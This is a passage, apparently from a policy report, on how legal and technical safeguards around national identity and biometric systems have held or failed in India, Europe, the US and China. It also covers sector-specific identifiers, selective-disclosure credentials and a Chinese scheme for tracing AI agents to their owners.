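The limit was hard to uphold in this case because the crime was terrible, a magistrate had backed the investigators, and India had no Aadhaar law to rely on. It held partly because UIDAI, which kept the data, defended it in court. A more compliant agency could have run the search in 2013, and nobody would have challenged it in court.

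### What Indian police can get now

Parliament put a similar ban into the Aadhaar Act in 2016. Section 29 forbids UIDAI to share "core" biometrics, meaning fingerprints and iris scans, with anyone for any reason, or to use them for anything except issuing numbers and authenticating people. But under section 33, a High Court judge can order UIDAI to release information that includes a person's photograph, which is not a core biometric, so police who obtain one could run their own face search with it.

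The national security clause in section 33 lifts the ban on using core biometrics for other purposes but leaves the ban on sharing them in place. Read literally, this means a senior official could direct UIDAI to run a fingerprint search itself and hand over only the name. No known case has tested this reading. Each direction lasts three months, and the reviewing committee can extend it for another three.

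Police have kept asking UIDAI to match fingerprints. In Bengaluru, they found the body of a woman aged about 25 to 30 in a canal and wanted UIDAI to match her prints. In the Karnataka High Court case *The State by Police Inspector v. Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology* (2025), UIDAI argued that the law forbade this and that its system could only compare a living person's finger with the record for a given identity number. The second claim cannot be complete, because UIDAI searches its entire database whenever someone new enrols. Its point about print quality is stronger, because a print lifted from paper or an object is harder to match than one from a scanner.

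Another case concerned a missing man from Hubballi. In 2023, his father learned that somebody had used the son's Aadhaar number, but UIDAI would not tell the police more. The judge agreed that only a High Court could order disclosure, according to Deccan Herald's *Only High Court can pass order on sharing Aadhaar data*. He then ordered UIDAI to tell the police only where the number had been used since December 2019, CourtBook's *Karnataka High Court orders UIDAI to share Aadhaar usage details* reports.

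The order was narrow and its purpose was humane, but it is in tension with the 2018 Aadhaar ruling. That ruling cut UIDAI's retention of authentication records to six months and relied on UIDAI not knowing where a device was, while the order assumes that UIDAI might have both old records and locations. It is unclear what UIDAI could supply.

The Bombay High Court has become less strict about Aadhaar data. In September 2025 it decided *State of Goa v. Unique Identification Authority of India*, a case about a foreigner who allegedly got an Aadhaar card without being eligible. According to Verdictum, the accused man was able to object, and the court held that biometrics have absolute protection but that a judge can release demographic information.

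Ten months later, in *The State of Maharashtra v. Unique Identification Authority of India* (2026), two judges of the same court, the Bombay High Court, heard a similar case about an Afghan man accused of using forged papers. They ordered UIDAI to give police his enrolment documents without hearing from him first, although section 33 requires a hearing. UIDAI's lawyer did not object. The judges also told UIDAI to work with the CBI and the police to preserve "all biometric data" on him and the other accused, and to notify police stations and service providers in every state.

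The judges added the words "in accordance with law", so UIDAI could read the order as excluding fingerprints and iris scans. But they also suggested that the state could have used the national security route, and invited the government to consider amending the Act to help investigators. The ban on giving police core biometrics has survived every known request since 2014, but it now depends on how UIDAI interprets that order and whether the legislature amends the Act.

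### Keeping fingerprints out of a central store

A government can avoid these disputes by never building a biometric database. German law explicitly bans a nationwide database of the biometrics in passports and identity cards. The fingerprints go on the document's chip, and the issuing office must delete its copy once it hands the document over. In 2007 the interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, and other conservatives argued for keeping the prints, but their Social Democratic coalition partners objected and parliament kept the ban.

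Germany has been less strict about facial photographs. Local offices keep them, and a 2017 law lets police and intelligence agencies retrieve them automatically. An officer still has to know whose photograph to ask for, so the system can't be used to search the country for an unknown face. Even so, the case shows that a rule against a central database can stay in force while officials connect the local ones.

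In 2009 the Dutch parliament approved a central store of fingerprints that prosecutors could use in some cases. Municipalities began taking four prints from each passport applicant and holding them locally until the central system was ready. In April 2011 the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, announced that storage would stop. In a trial in Roermond, the prints on about a fifth of documents could not be verified.

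Privacy campaigners fought the Dutch plan to store fingerprints centrally, and in 2014 an appeal court in The Hague ruled that central storage was unlawful. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, saying the campaign group should not have brought the case in a civil court. So the Netherlands has no central fingerprint store mainly because the fingerprints were of poor quality, a problem that better scanners could solve.

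In March 2012 France's Constitutional Council struck down a planned file of nearly the whole population's fingerprints and photographs. The council objected to the file's size, to its use of fingerprints that police could match to traces left at a crime scene, and to the law's permission for police to search it for purposes other than checking identity documents.

Four years later the government created a central file anyway, through a decree published over a holiday weekend in October 2016. The file covered about 60 million people. The decree left out the feature that had worried the council most, the ability to search for a name from a fingerprint or a face. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, upheld the decree in 2018.

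France's 2012 ban on searching the database has held on paper, but the database itself came back. A government-commissioned audit in January 2017 found that it could technically be used for identification. France now relies on the same kind of barrier as India, a rule about how officials use a database that already exists.

### Countries that refused a universal number

In April 1991, Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down the personal number inherited from the communist state, holding that a general, uniform number for unrestricted use was unconstitutional. The court reasoned that such a number lets officials combine a person's records without that person's knowledge.

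The government was slow to give up the number, but the legal limit held in 1995, when the court struck down part of an austerity package that would have extended the number's use. A 1996 law then gave people separate numbers for the population register, taxes and social security.

Later governments did not overturn the 1991 ruling against universal identification numbers, but they found ways around it. Identity cards issued since 2016 can carry the tax and social security numbers on one chip. A 2015 law also set up a central register of face templates made from official photographs. Because a face search can find a person's record without any number, the ban protects people less than it once did.

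In December 1983 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down parts of a census law and recognised a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that people should generally decide who learns what about them. The court regarded a uniform personal number as a decisive step towards recording each citizen's whole personality, and for decades politicians took the ruling as a ban on such numbers.

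The erosion began in 2008, when Germany started giving every resident, including newborns, a tax number. The finance ministry said it was for taxes. In 2021 parliament made the same number the common identifier for about 50 public registers, so that people would not have to submit the same documents repeatedly. Ulrich Kelber, then the federal data protection commissioner, thought this was unconstitutional and proposed separate numbers for each branch of government. The law adds some protection, including a tool that lets people see which agencies have exchanged their data. But Germany still got a universal number through function creep, despite having one of the best-known privacy judgments in the world.

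### Deletion dates and the right to another document

Limits on how long data may be kept are tedious to obey. The clearest test comes from Britain, though it concerns police photographs rather than a national register. In 2012 the High Court ruled that London's Metropolitan Police was unlawfully keeping custody photographs of people who had not been convicted, and gave the force months to change its policy. In 2023 the biometrics commissioner, Fraser Sampson, said police still held perhaps 3 million such pictures. Ministers had said that the computers could not delete them automatically and that deleting them by hand would cost too much. Nobody openly defied the court, but the police had bought a system that made pictures easier to keep than to delete.

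India's Supreme Court also ordered, in September 2013, that nobody should suffer for lacking a card from Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. Six months later, in the Goa case, the judges complained of getting letters about officials who still insisted on one. They told every authority to change its forms "forthwith", and the Solicitor General promised to do so immediately, according to Business Standard.

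Indian officials went on asking for Aadhaar numbers after the court order, which was addressed to thousands of offices and had less effect than each office's own instructions. By 2017 Jharkhand was declaring ration cards void if they had no Aadhaar number, although the 2016 Act had given governments a legal basis for demanding one. Where alternatives have worked, as with Andhra Pradesh's manual payments, the official at the counter had the power and the means to use them.

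### Regulators and access logs

An independent regulator can challenge a scheme before it harms anyone. Mexico's INAI helped to overturn the 2021 phone register, but the country abolished INAI three years after the ruling. In 2016 France's data protection authority advised that parliament should debate the new central file first, but its advice was not binding. Kelber, Germany's regulator, also challenged a scheme and lost. None of the three regulators could stop a government that had a majority.

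In Estonia, most of the state uses a single number to identify each resident, but residents can log in to a government portal and see which agencies have looked at their data. The portal shows this only for databases connected to its tracking tool. Anyone who finds an odd entry can ask for an explanation, and the Data Protection Inspectorate has punished officials, including police officers, who looked people up out of curiosity.

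There is good evidence that Estonia's log of register look-ups deters nosy individuals, since a clerk who knows that a neighbour can see a look-up has a reason not to make it. The log is a much weaker safeguard against look-ups that the law allows or a government orders, and agencies can hide entries that would reveal an investigation. It also didn't stop a hacker who exploited a flaw in a state service in 2021 and downloaded 286,438 identity photographs. No Estonian government is known to have tried to use the registers against a section of the population, so nobody knows whether the log would restrain one that did.

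### Europe's ban on live face recognition

The European Union's AI Act has restricted police use of real-time face identification in public places since February 2025. Police may use it only to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They also need a national law that permits it and approval from a judge or an independent authority. The Act does not apply to national security.

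Hungary tested the ban within weeks, in March 2025, when its parliament outlawed Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended one. The law passed in one day and covers even offences like jaywalking, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*. Before the law, police could use face recognition for a misdemeanour only if the penalty included detention, as CMS's *Hungary amends constitutional and statutory provisions on the right of assembly* explains.

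heise online's *Pride parades* reported that a European Commission spokesman said the Commission would not hesitate to defend EU law. People saw face recognition vans at the Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs that year. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reported that the use of the technology remained unchallenged a year later. ECNL, a European group that works on civil society law, had helped organise the opposition.

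The dispute depends on the meaning of "real-time". ECNL and three partner organisations argued that the Hungarian law probably breaks the ban. But if police film a march and search for the faces days later, the AI Act treats this as a high-risk use, which it regulates but does not forbid. The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but that July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The changes it lists don't affect the real-time ban. Until December 2027, a police force that waits before searching its footage can avoid both the ban and the high-risk rules, although ordinary data protection law still applies.

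The marchers in Budapest were protected by their numbers. Between 200,000 and 300,000 people turned up, a record, and the police later said they would not pursue those who took part, though prosecutors did open cases against organisers. Hungary changed its government in April 2026, and in October the new parliament removed restrictions on LGBTQ content from an earlier law, according to Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026). That law, on child protection, dates from 2021, while the wider police power to use face recognition dates from 2025.

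### Exempting the agencies that matter most

Russia's December 2022 law on biometric data set up a single state system for face images and voice recordings. It allows people to refuse to join and forbids companies to turn away customers who refuse. But it exempts defence, state security and policing, and provides for the system's operator to pass data to the Interior Ministry and the FSB, the domestic security service. People who refuse to register their faces with a bank can still be stopped after passing cameras in the Moscow metro.

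A limit like this doesn't apply to the agencies most able to restrict people, so they have no need to breach it. The AI Act and India's section 33 have similar gaps. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a spy who can see the log of searches will know to leave. Russia's exemption covers whole fields of state activity, but an exemption can be limited to one person for a fixed time, with a judge's approval.

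Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability procedures without meaningful enforcement. The term fits Russia's right of refusal fairly well, but applying it to Kenya's rule on impact assessments would be unfair because courts used that rule to halt two rollouts, even though the government eventually went ahead.

### America's law against merging records

The US Privacy Act of 1974 was meant to stop the government from combining its files. In the 1960s officials had proposed a national data centre that would combine agencies' records, probably using Social Security numbers. The proposal outraged the public, and Congress responded by forbidding agencies to disclose personal records to one another without consent, except in listed circumstances. In 1988 it added rules for computer matching and stated that they did not authorise a national data bank.

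The Act has always had a large loophole. An agency may share records for a "routine use", meaning any purpose compatible with the one it collected them for, and the agency writes its own list of routine uses. But it must publish the list and let people comment before a new use begins.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to help states check the citizenship of voters. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) already ran a system called SAVE that public bodies used to check the citizenship and immigration status of noncitizens applying for benefits. On 22 May DHS launched a much larger version, which drew on Social Security records, covered citizens born in the United States and let a state check many people at once. DHS did not publish a notice until October, five months after the launch.

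The League of Women Voters and EPIC sued in September 2025 over the new version of a federal data system for checking citizenship. The judge refused their request for an emergency halt because they could not yet show irreparable harm. States then ran their voter rolls through the system, and some cancelled the registrations of citizens it had wrongly flagged. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the new version on 22 June 2026 in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). She found that it broke the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act, and that the agencies had known it did. By then, tens of millions of voter records had gone through it, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

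The government tried to keep the system running through a separate case in Florida, a move EPIC called "procedural maneuvering". An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September by six votes to three, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026).

In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the US Supreme Court majority based its reasoning on a 1996 immigration law. That law provides that, "notwithstanding" any other law, no agency or official may restrict anyone from sending DHS information about a person's citizenship or immigration status. The majority inferred that Congress must also have authorised DHS to request and receive that information, because otherwise an official would have to break either the 1996 law or the Privacy Act.

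Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, answered that when a statute forbids disclosure, the statute itself restricts it, not an official or an agency. The majority called this distinction illusory because officials restrict disclosure whenever they invoke a statute. Jackson's reading seems closer to the text, which lists who may not restrict the flow of information and does not mention Congress. The majority opinion also barely addresses a consequence of its own reading. If a general "notwithstanding" clause can override the Privacy Act without naming it, there may be other clauses already in law that do the same.

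The Supreme Court found only that the government would probably win the case, and the appeal continues. But its order took effect before the November elections, so in practice it settled the matter for those elections. In June 2025 the court had likewise let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by Trump, use Social Security records while a Privacy Act case went on. A law enforced through lawsuits lets the government use the merged records while the courts decide.

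| Feature | Test | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on giving police fingerprints (India) | Goa case, 2013–14, and later police requests | Held, but a 2026 order puts it under strain | High for 2014, medium since |
| No central fingerprint store (Germany) | Proposal to keep prints, 2007 | Held for fingerprints; police can retrieve photographs | Medium |
| No central fingerprint store (Netherlands) | 2009 law creating one | Government gave up, mainly over quality | High |
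| No central fingerprint store (France) | 2016 decree | Store returned without a search function | High |
| No universal number (Hungary) | Attempt to extend the old number, 1995 | Held, then lost force as cards and face searches changed | Medium |
| No universal number (Germany) | 2021 law reusing the tax number | Failed | High |
| Retention limit (Britain) | Police kept custody photographs after a 2012 ruling | Failed in practice | High |
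| Guaranteed alternative (India) | Officials demanded Aadhaar despite court orders | Failed | High |
| Independent regulator | Mexico's phone register, France's central file | One win, followed by abolition; one warning ignored | Medium |
| Access logs open to citizens (Estonia) | Officials looking people up out of curiosity | Works against individuals; no known test against a government | Medium for individuals |
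| Ban on real-time face identification (EU) | Hungary's 2025 Pride law | No enforcement a year later; unclear whether the ban applied | Low |
| Broad security exemption (Russia) | None needed, since the limits never bound security agencies | No protection from them | High |
| Ban on merging records (United States) | Expanded SAVE system, 2025–26 | Struck down, then revived during the appeal | High so far; final ruling open |

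## Can technical design stop records from being joined?

In September 2026, the US Supreme Court let the government resume using its merged citizenship records. There was no technical barrier to doing so, because the agencies had already pooled the data. Some engineers have tried to build identity systems in which a new law or court ruling would not be enough to join people's records. One way to test such a system is to suppose that parliament has repealed every rule protecting the data, and ask what officials could immediately do with the files and keys they already hold.

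### A different number for each office

Since 2004 Austria has used sector-specific identifiers, so each branch of government knows the same person by a different number. A central body, the Source Number Register Authority, calculates them. Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher (2026), in *bPk#*, set out the steps:

1. The authority takes the person's number in the population register and encrypts it with a secret key. The result is the person's source number.
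2. It adds a code for the sector, such as tax or health.
3. It puts the combined text through a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a string of fixed length and that nobody can practically run backwards.
4. The tax office or health service receives only that string and files the person's records under it.

In short,

sector number = Hash(Encrypt(secret key, resident number), sector code).

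A different sector code gives a completely different string. The same woman might be "pX7k…" to the tax office and "9RbQ…" to the health service (both strings are invented), and the first string would not help anyone find the second.

The secret key matters because Austria publishes the rest of the method, as the law requires (Jusline's *§ 9 E-GovG Bereichsspezifisches Personenkennzeichen (bPK)* gives the text). If the authority hashed resident numbers directly, anyone with a list of them could run them through the formula and match each person's tax number to their health number. Now they would also need the key.

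Suppose an official gets hold of the complete tax and health files.

| What the official wants to do | With the two files alone | With the authority's help |
|---|---|---|
| Match the files by number | Impossible in practice | Easy |
| Find the name behind a number | Only if the file lists names | Easy |
| Match the files by name and birth date | Possible, with some errors | Unnecessary |

Government files usually list names. When someone logs in to oesterreich.gv.at, Austria's main government portal, the portal receives their name, date of birth and one sector number. It also receives encrypted versions of their numbers for other sectors, which an office can use to ask another office about that person without learning the number used there. According to Digital Austria's *Sector-specific personal identifier (ssPIN)*, an office may use another sector's number only in this encrypted form.

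Everybody has to trust the register authority. Krenn and colleagues point out that it can link a person's numbers across sectors and identify that person. It also takes part in every login, so it learns who uses which service and when. It handles more than 2.5 billion queries a year, partly because private companies have been able to use the system since 2018. If parliament repealed the safeguards, a minister who controlled the authority could order it to match everyone's numbers, although a clerk with two files still couldn't match them.

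Krenn and colleagues propose letting people's devices calculate their sector numbers. An older Austrian citizen card did this, but services couldn't tell genuine numbers from invented ones. In the new design, the device attaches a mathematical proof that the number is genuine, which takes less than 5 milliseconds to produce and less than 10 to check. The authority would no longer see ordinary logins, but it could still link and unmask people because Austrian law gives it tasks that require this.

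India has a weaker version of the same idea. People can give a bank a temporary token instead of their Aadhaar number, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026). This hides the number from the bank but not from UIDAI, which has to convert the token back into the number.

Separate numbers can make public services harder to improve. Britain has them by accident, with one for health, another for tax and benefits, and others for driving and education. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, treats the difficulty of linking these records as an obstacle to better services. Austria has deliberately kept its records somewhat difficult to link.

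### Keeping the fingerprint on the card

Sector numbers do not protect a central store of fingerprints. A government can avoid having one by storing each person's fingerprint template only on their own card. In the simplest version, a scanner reads the template from the card and compares it with the person's finger. With on-card matching, the scanner sends the new fingerprint to the card's chip, which makes the comparison and returns a yes or no, so the template never leaves the chip. The scanner's operator could still save the new fingerprint, so people have to trust the operator as well as the chip's maker. They also have to trust the issuing office to delete its copy.

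Storing fingerprint templates only on people's own cards or phones would still limit police searches if the law changed. Police with a fingerprint from a protest would have no central database to search, and the government would have to collect everyone's prints again, perhaps over years of card renewals. Officers who seize a card or phone get at most one person's data, although Woodruff and colleagues note that keeping templates on a device does not protect them from someone who takes the device.

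Without a central store, an office mainly loses deduplication. It can compare names and birth dates, but it can't detect that the same person has enrolled under two names. How much this matters depends on how common such fraud is. Jharkhand's ration lists had few invented households, so a card system might have lost little there.

Replacing a lost identity card is also harder when fingerprints are stored only on the card. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (Mayrhofer, Roland and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of storage with a central database. The operator of a central database can watch, change or block the use of anyone's identity. A card gives its owner control, but a person who loses it is locked out of services. To replace it, the issuing office must establish who the person is from documents and witnesses, because it has no stored fingerprint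 to compare.

### Proving one fact without showing the rest

A card or phone can also limit what a service learns. With selective disclosure, a woman can prove to a website that she is over 18 without giving her name or birthday. The usual method works as follows:

1. The issuer, normally a government office, writes down each fact about her separately, including "over 18: yes".
2. It adds a random string, called a salt, to each fact and hashes the result.
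3. It signs the whole list of hashes with a private key that only it holds.
4. Her phone sends the website the signed list, the fact "over 18: yes" and the salt for that fact.
5. The website hashes the fact with its salt, finds the result in the list and checks the issuer's signature.

The website can't learn anything from the other hashes because they are salted. Without salts, it could hash all of the roughly 40,000 possible birth dates of living people and see which one was on the list. The credential also contains a public key, and the matching private key stays in a secure chip in her phone. The phone uses the private key to sign a new random message each time, so a copied credential is useless on another phone.

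But the signed list looks the same every time she uses it, so a pharmacy and a dating site can compare what they received and see that they have the same customer, even though neither knows her name. According to *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), anyone who can link a person's transactions can build a profile of them. A system that prevents this linking has *unlinkability*.

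One solution is to issue credentials in batches. The phone receives, say, 30 copies of the same credential, each with new salts, a new key and a new signature, and uses each copy once. The pharmacy and the dating site then have nothing in common to compare. But the issuer made every copy, and if it kept a list of them, it could identify the holder from any signature a service shows it. *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (II)*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), adds that the issuer might get this information indirectly, through the system for checking whether a credential has been cancelled.

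With a zero-knowledge proof, the phone itself checks that the credential's signature is valid, the credential has not expired and the holder is over 18. It then sends a piece of data that could exist only if all the checks had passed, without sending the signature. The phone mixes new random numbers into every proof, so two proofs from the same credential share no value that could link them.

| What the phone sends | Can two services link her visits? | Can a service and the issuer identify her? |
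|---|---|---|
| The same signed credential each time | Yes | Yes |
| A single-use copy | No | Yes |
| A zero-knowledge proof | No | No |

The table covers only the credential. Services can still link her visits if she gives them her name or uses the same internet address.

### Europe's wallets are late

EU law requires every member state to offer a Digital Identity Wallet by 24 December 2026. The wallet is a phone app for official credentials such as an identity card or driving licence. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 member states would miss the deadline. In early December, a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, said that practically no country would meet it, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Ozols also said that using the wallet would be optional.

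The wallet's salted hashes and single-use copies protect people well against services that combine their records. Rufini and Visconti (2026), in *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture*, explain that the EU's technical framework accepts that issuers and services could still link people's transactions, and relies on audits and organisational rules to deter them. Because the state, or a body acting for it, issues the main identity credential, governments hold most of the remaining ability to track people, and they would still have it if the law changed.

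Zero-knowledge proofs would remove it. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, reports that the European Commission has published two specifications for them, and that one method takes less than a second on a phone and requires no change to how governments issue credentials. But at the end of October 2026, the Commission's model app did not enable them. The *Report on the Architecture of the EUDI-Wallet* (vzbv, 2025), an expert report for Germany's consumer federation, concluded that the specification at the time fell short on privacy and security and needed major revision.

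Unlinkability can also make fraud easier. Rufini and Visconti imagined Alice, who has an identity credential but no degree, and Bob, who has a degree. A service asks for both credentials. Alice and Bob run software that forwards the service's challenge to both their phones, collects two genuine signatures and presents them as one person's. The attack worked on the Commission's test software with two Android phones, and usually took less than 0.2 seconds.

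The service can't detect this fraud because each credential has an unrelated key, which keeps people from being tracked. Giving all of a person's credentials the same key would stop the fraud but make tracking possible again. Rufini and Visconti suggest that an issuer could instead certify in advance that certain keys are in the same phone, and the user would reveal only the link needed for each transaction. This adds less than half a millisecond to the service's checks, so governments can prevent this fraud and still protect privacy.

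People also have to choose well what to reveal. *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (Zingg, Kostiainen and colleagues, 2026) found that users made mistakes in about 15% of disclosure decisions, and that showing them advice from experts and other users cut this to about 7%. Advice helps less when someone knows that a landlord is asking for too much information but needs the flat.

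The Swiss e-ID, which voters narrowly approved in 2025, works much like the EU wallet. The government chose to start with ordinary signatures and single-use copies while it paid for research on stronger unlinkability. The launch has been delayed again. Swissinfo's *Swiss e-ID delayed to beef up security* (2026) reported in June that it would not happen in 2026. Netzwoche's *Die E-ID kommt später als geplant* (2026) reported that the Federal Office of Justice said new developments in AI called for extra security measures and gave no new date. By October there was a proposal to introduce a slimmed-down version first, according to Inside IT's *E-ID to Go* (2026).

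### China hides names from companies

China has built a system that protects people's identities from companies but not from the state. Under rules in force since July 2025, a person can prove their identity to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, instead of to each website. In the service's anonymous mode, the website receives a reference number and confirmation that the person is real, but no name. Each website gets a different number for the same person, much as Austrian offices get different sector numbers.

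This improves privacy if a website leaks its data or wants to sell it. But the ministry knows which person each reference belongs to. If a website gives the police a reference along with someone's posts, the ministry can identify the author without help from any other agency.

A newer system extends the idea to AI agents that act for a person, for example by making bookings. In July 2026 its builders described it in a paper. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, include staff of the company that helped design it and of state bodies that run it. The system divides the information between two agencies:

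1. The owner proves their identity to the police ministry's service, which checks their face.
2. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a body under China's economic planning agency, a reference number without a name.
3. The Center links that number to each agent the owner registers. The agent can then prove to services that a verified person is responsible for it.
4. To trace an agent, a legal authority gets the reference from the Center and takes it to the ministry, which supplies the name.

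A thief or corrupt employee with access to only one agency's records could not connect an agent to a named person. In this respect the Chinese design is stronger than Austria's, where a single authority can do all the linking. But the paper says the separation is "structural and procedural, not cryptographic", and that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone.

No technical control blocks an improper request for a trace, and nobody tells the owner when a trace happens. Each agency may log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to see the whole trace. The Center can also see all of one owner's agents and cut them off, which the paper calls a "pseudonymous kill switch". Only procedure stops it from doing so without a formal government request. The paper does not specify which agencies may make such a request or whether an owner could appeal.

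He and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that agents can cause harm, so victims need a legal way to reach the person responsible. They concede that splitting the key among several parties would resist abuse better, but they expect the state would appoint those parties too. They think their design is justified only where companies threaten privacy more than the state does and courts restrain the authority that does the tracing. They decline to say whether China meets those conditions. Chinese police answer to no independent court, which counts against using the system there under the paper's own conditions.

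Registration is voluntary under current law, but services can demand it, so owners may come under pressure to register. The builders planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026, and the paper contains no data on how the system works in practice.

### Ways around the design

Face recognition doesn't require a credential. Someone can prove her age with a perfect zero-knowledge proof and then walk past a police camera that compares her face with a watchlist. Countries that keep fingerprints only on cards often still keep photographs for passports and driving licences, and police can search those if the law allows it.

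Systems that let people identify themselves without carrying anything may add more cameras. Mayrhofer and colleagues propose one for everyday tasks such as boarding a bus or opening a door. A sensor recognises the person and contacts an online service of the person's choice, which holds their credentials and controls what it reveals. This avoids a central database but requires biometric sensors wherever people use the system. Mayrhofer and colleagues expect the businesses that check identities to operate most of the sensors. People would have to trust that the sensors were running the approved software and not saving their faces.

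Record linkage can also match many records that lack a common identity number, since a shared name, district and date of birth can be enough. Austria's tax and health files would be safe from this only if they left such details out, but a hospital needs to know its patients' names. A phone number or email address in both files would make matching easier. Sector-specific identifiers therefore protect people better against leaks and clerks who snoop than against a government willing to accept some wrong matches.

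None of these designs stops a state from cutting someone off, because whoever issues a credential can cancel it. Porcelli acknowledges that this is true even with zero-knowledge proofs. His own proposal would at least delay the effect. A person would use their wallet to collect a supply of anonymous tokens, then spend them at websites that require proof that a visitor is human. If the state cancelled the person's identity credential, they could not get more tokens, but those they already had would work until they expired.
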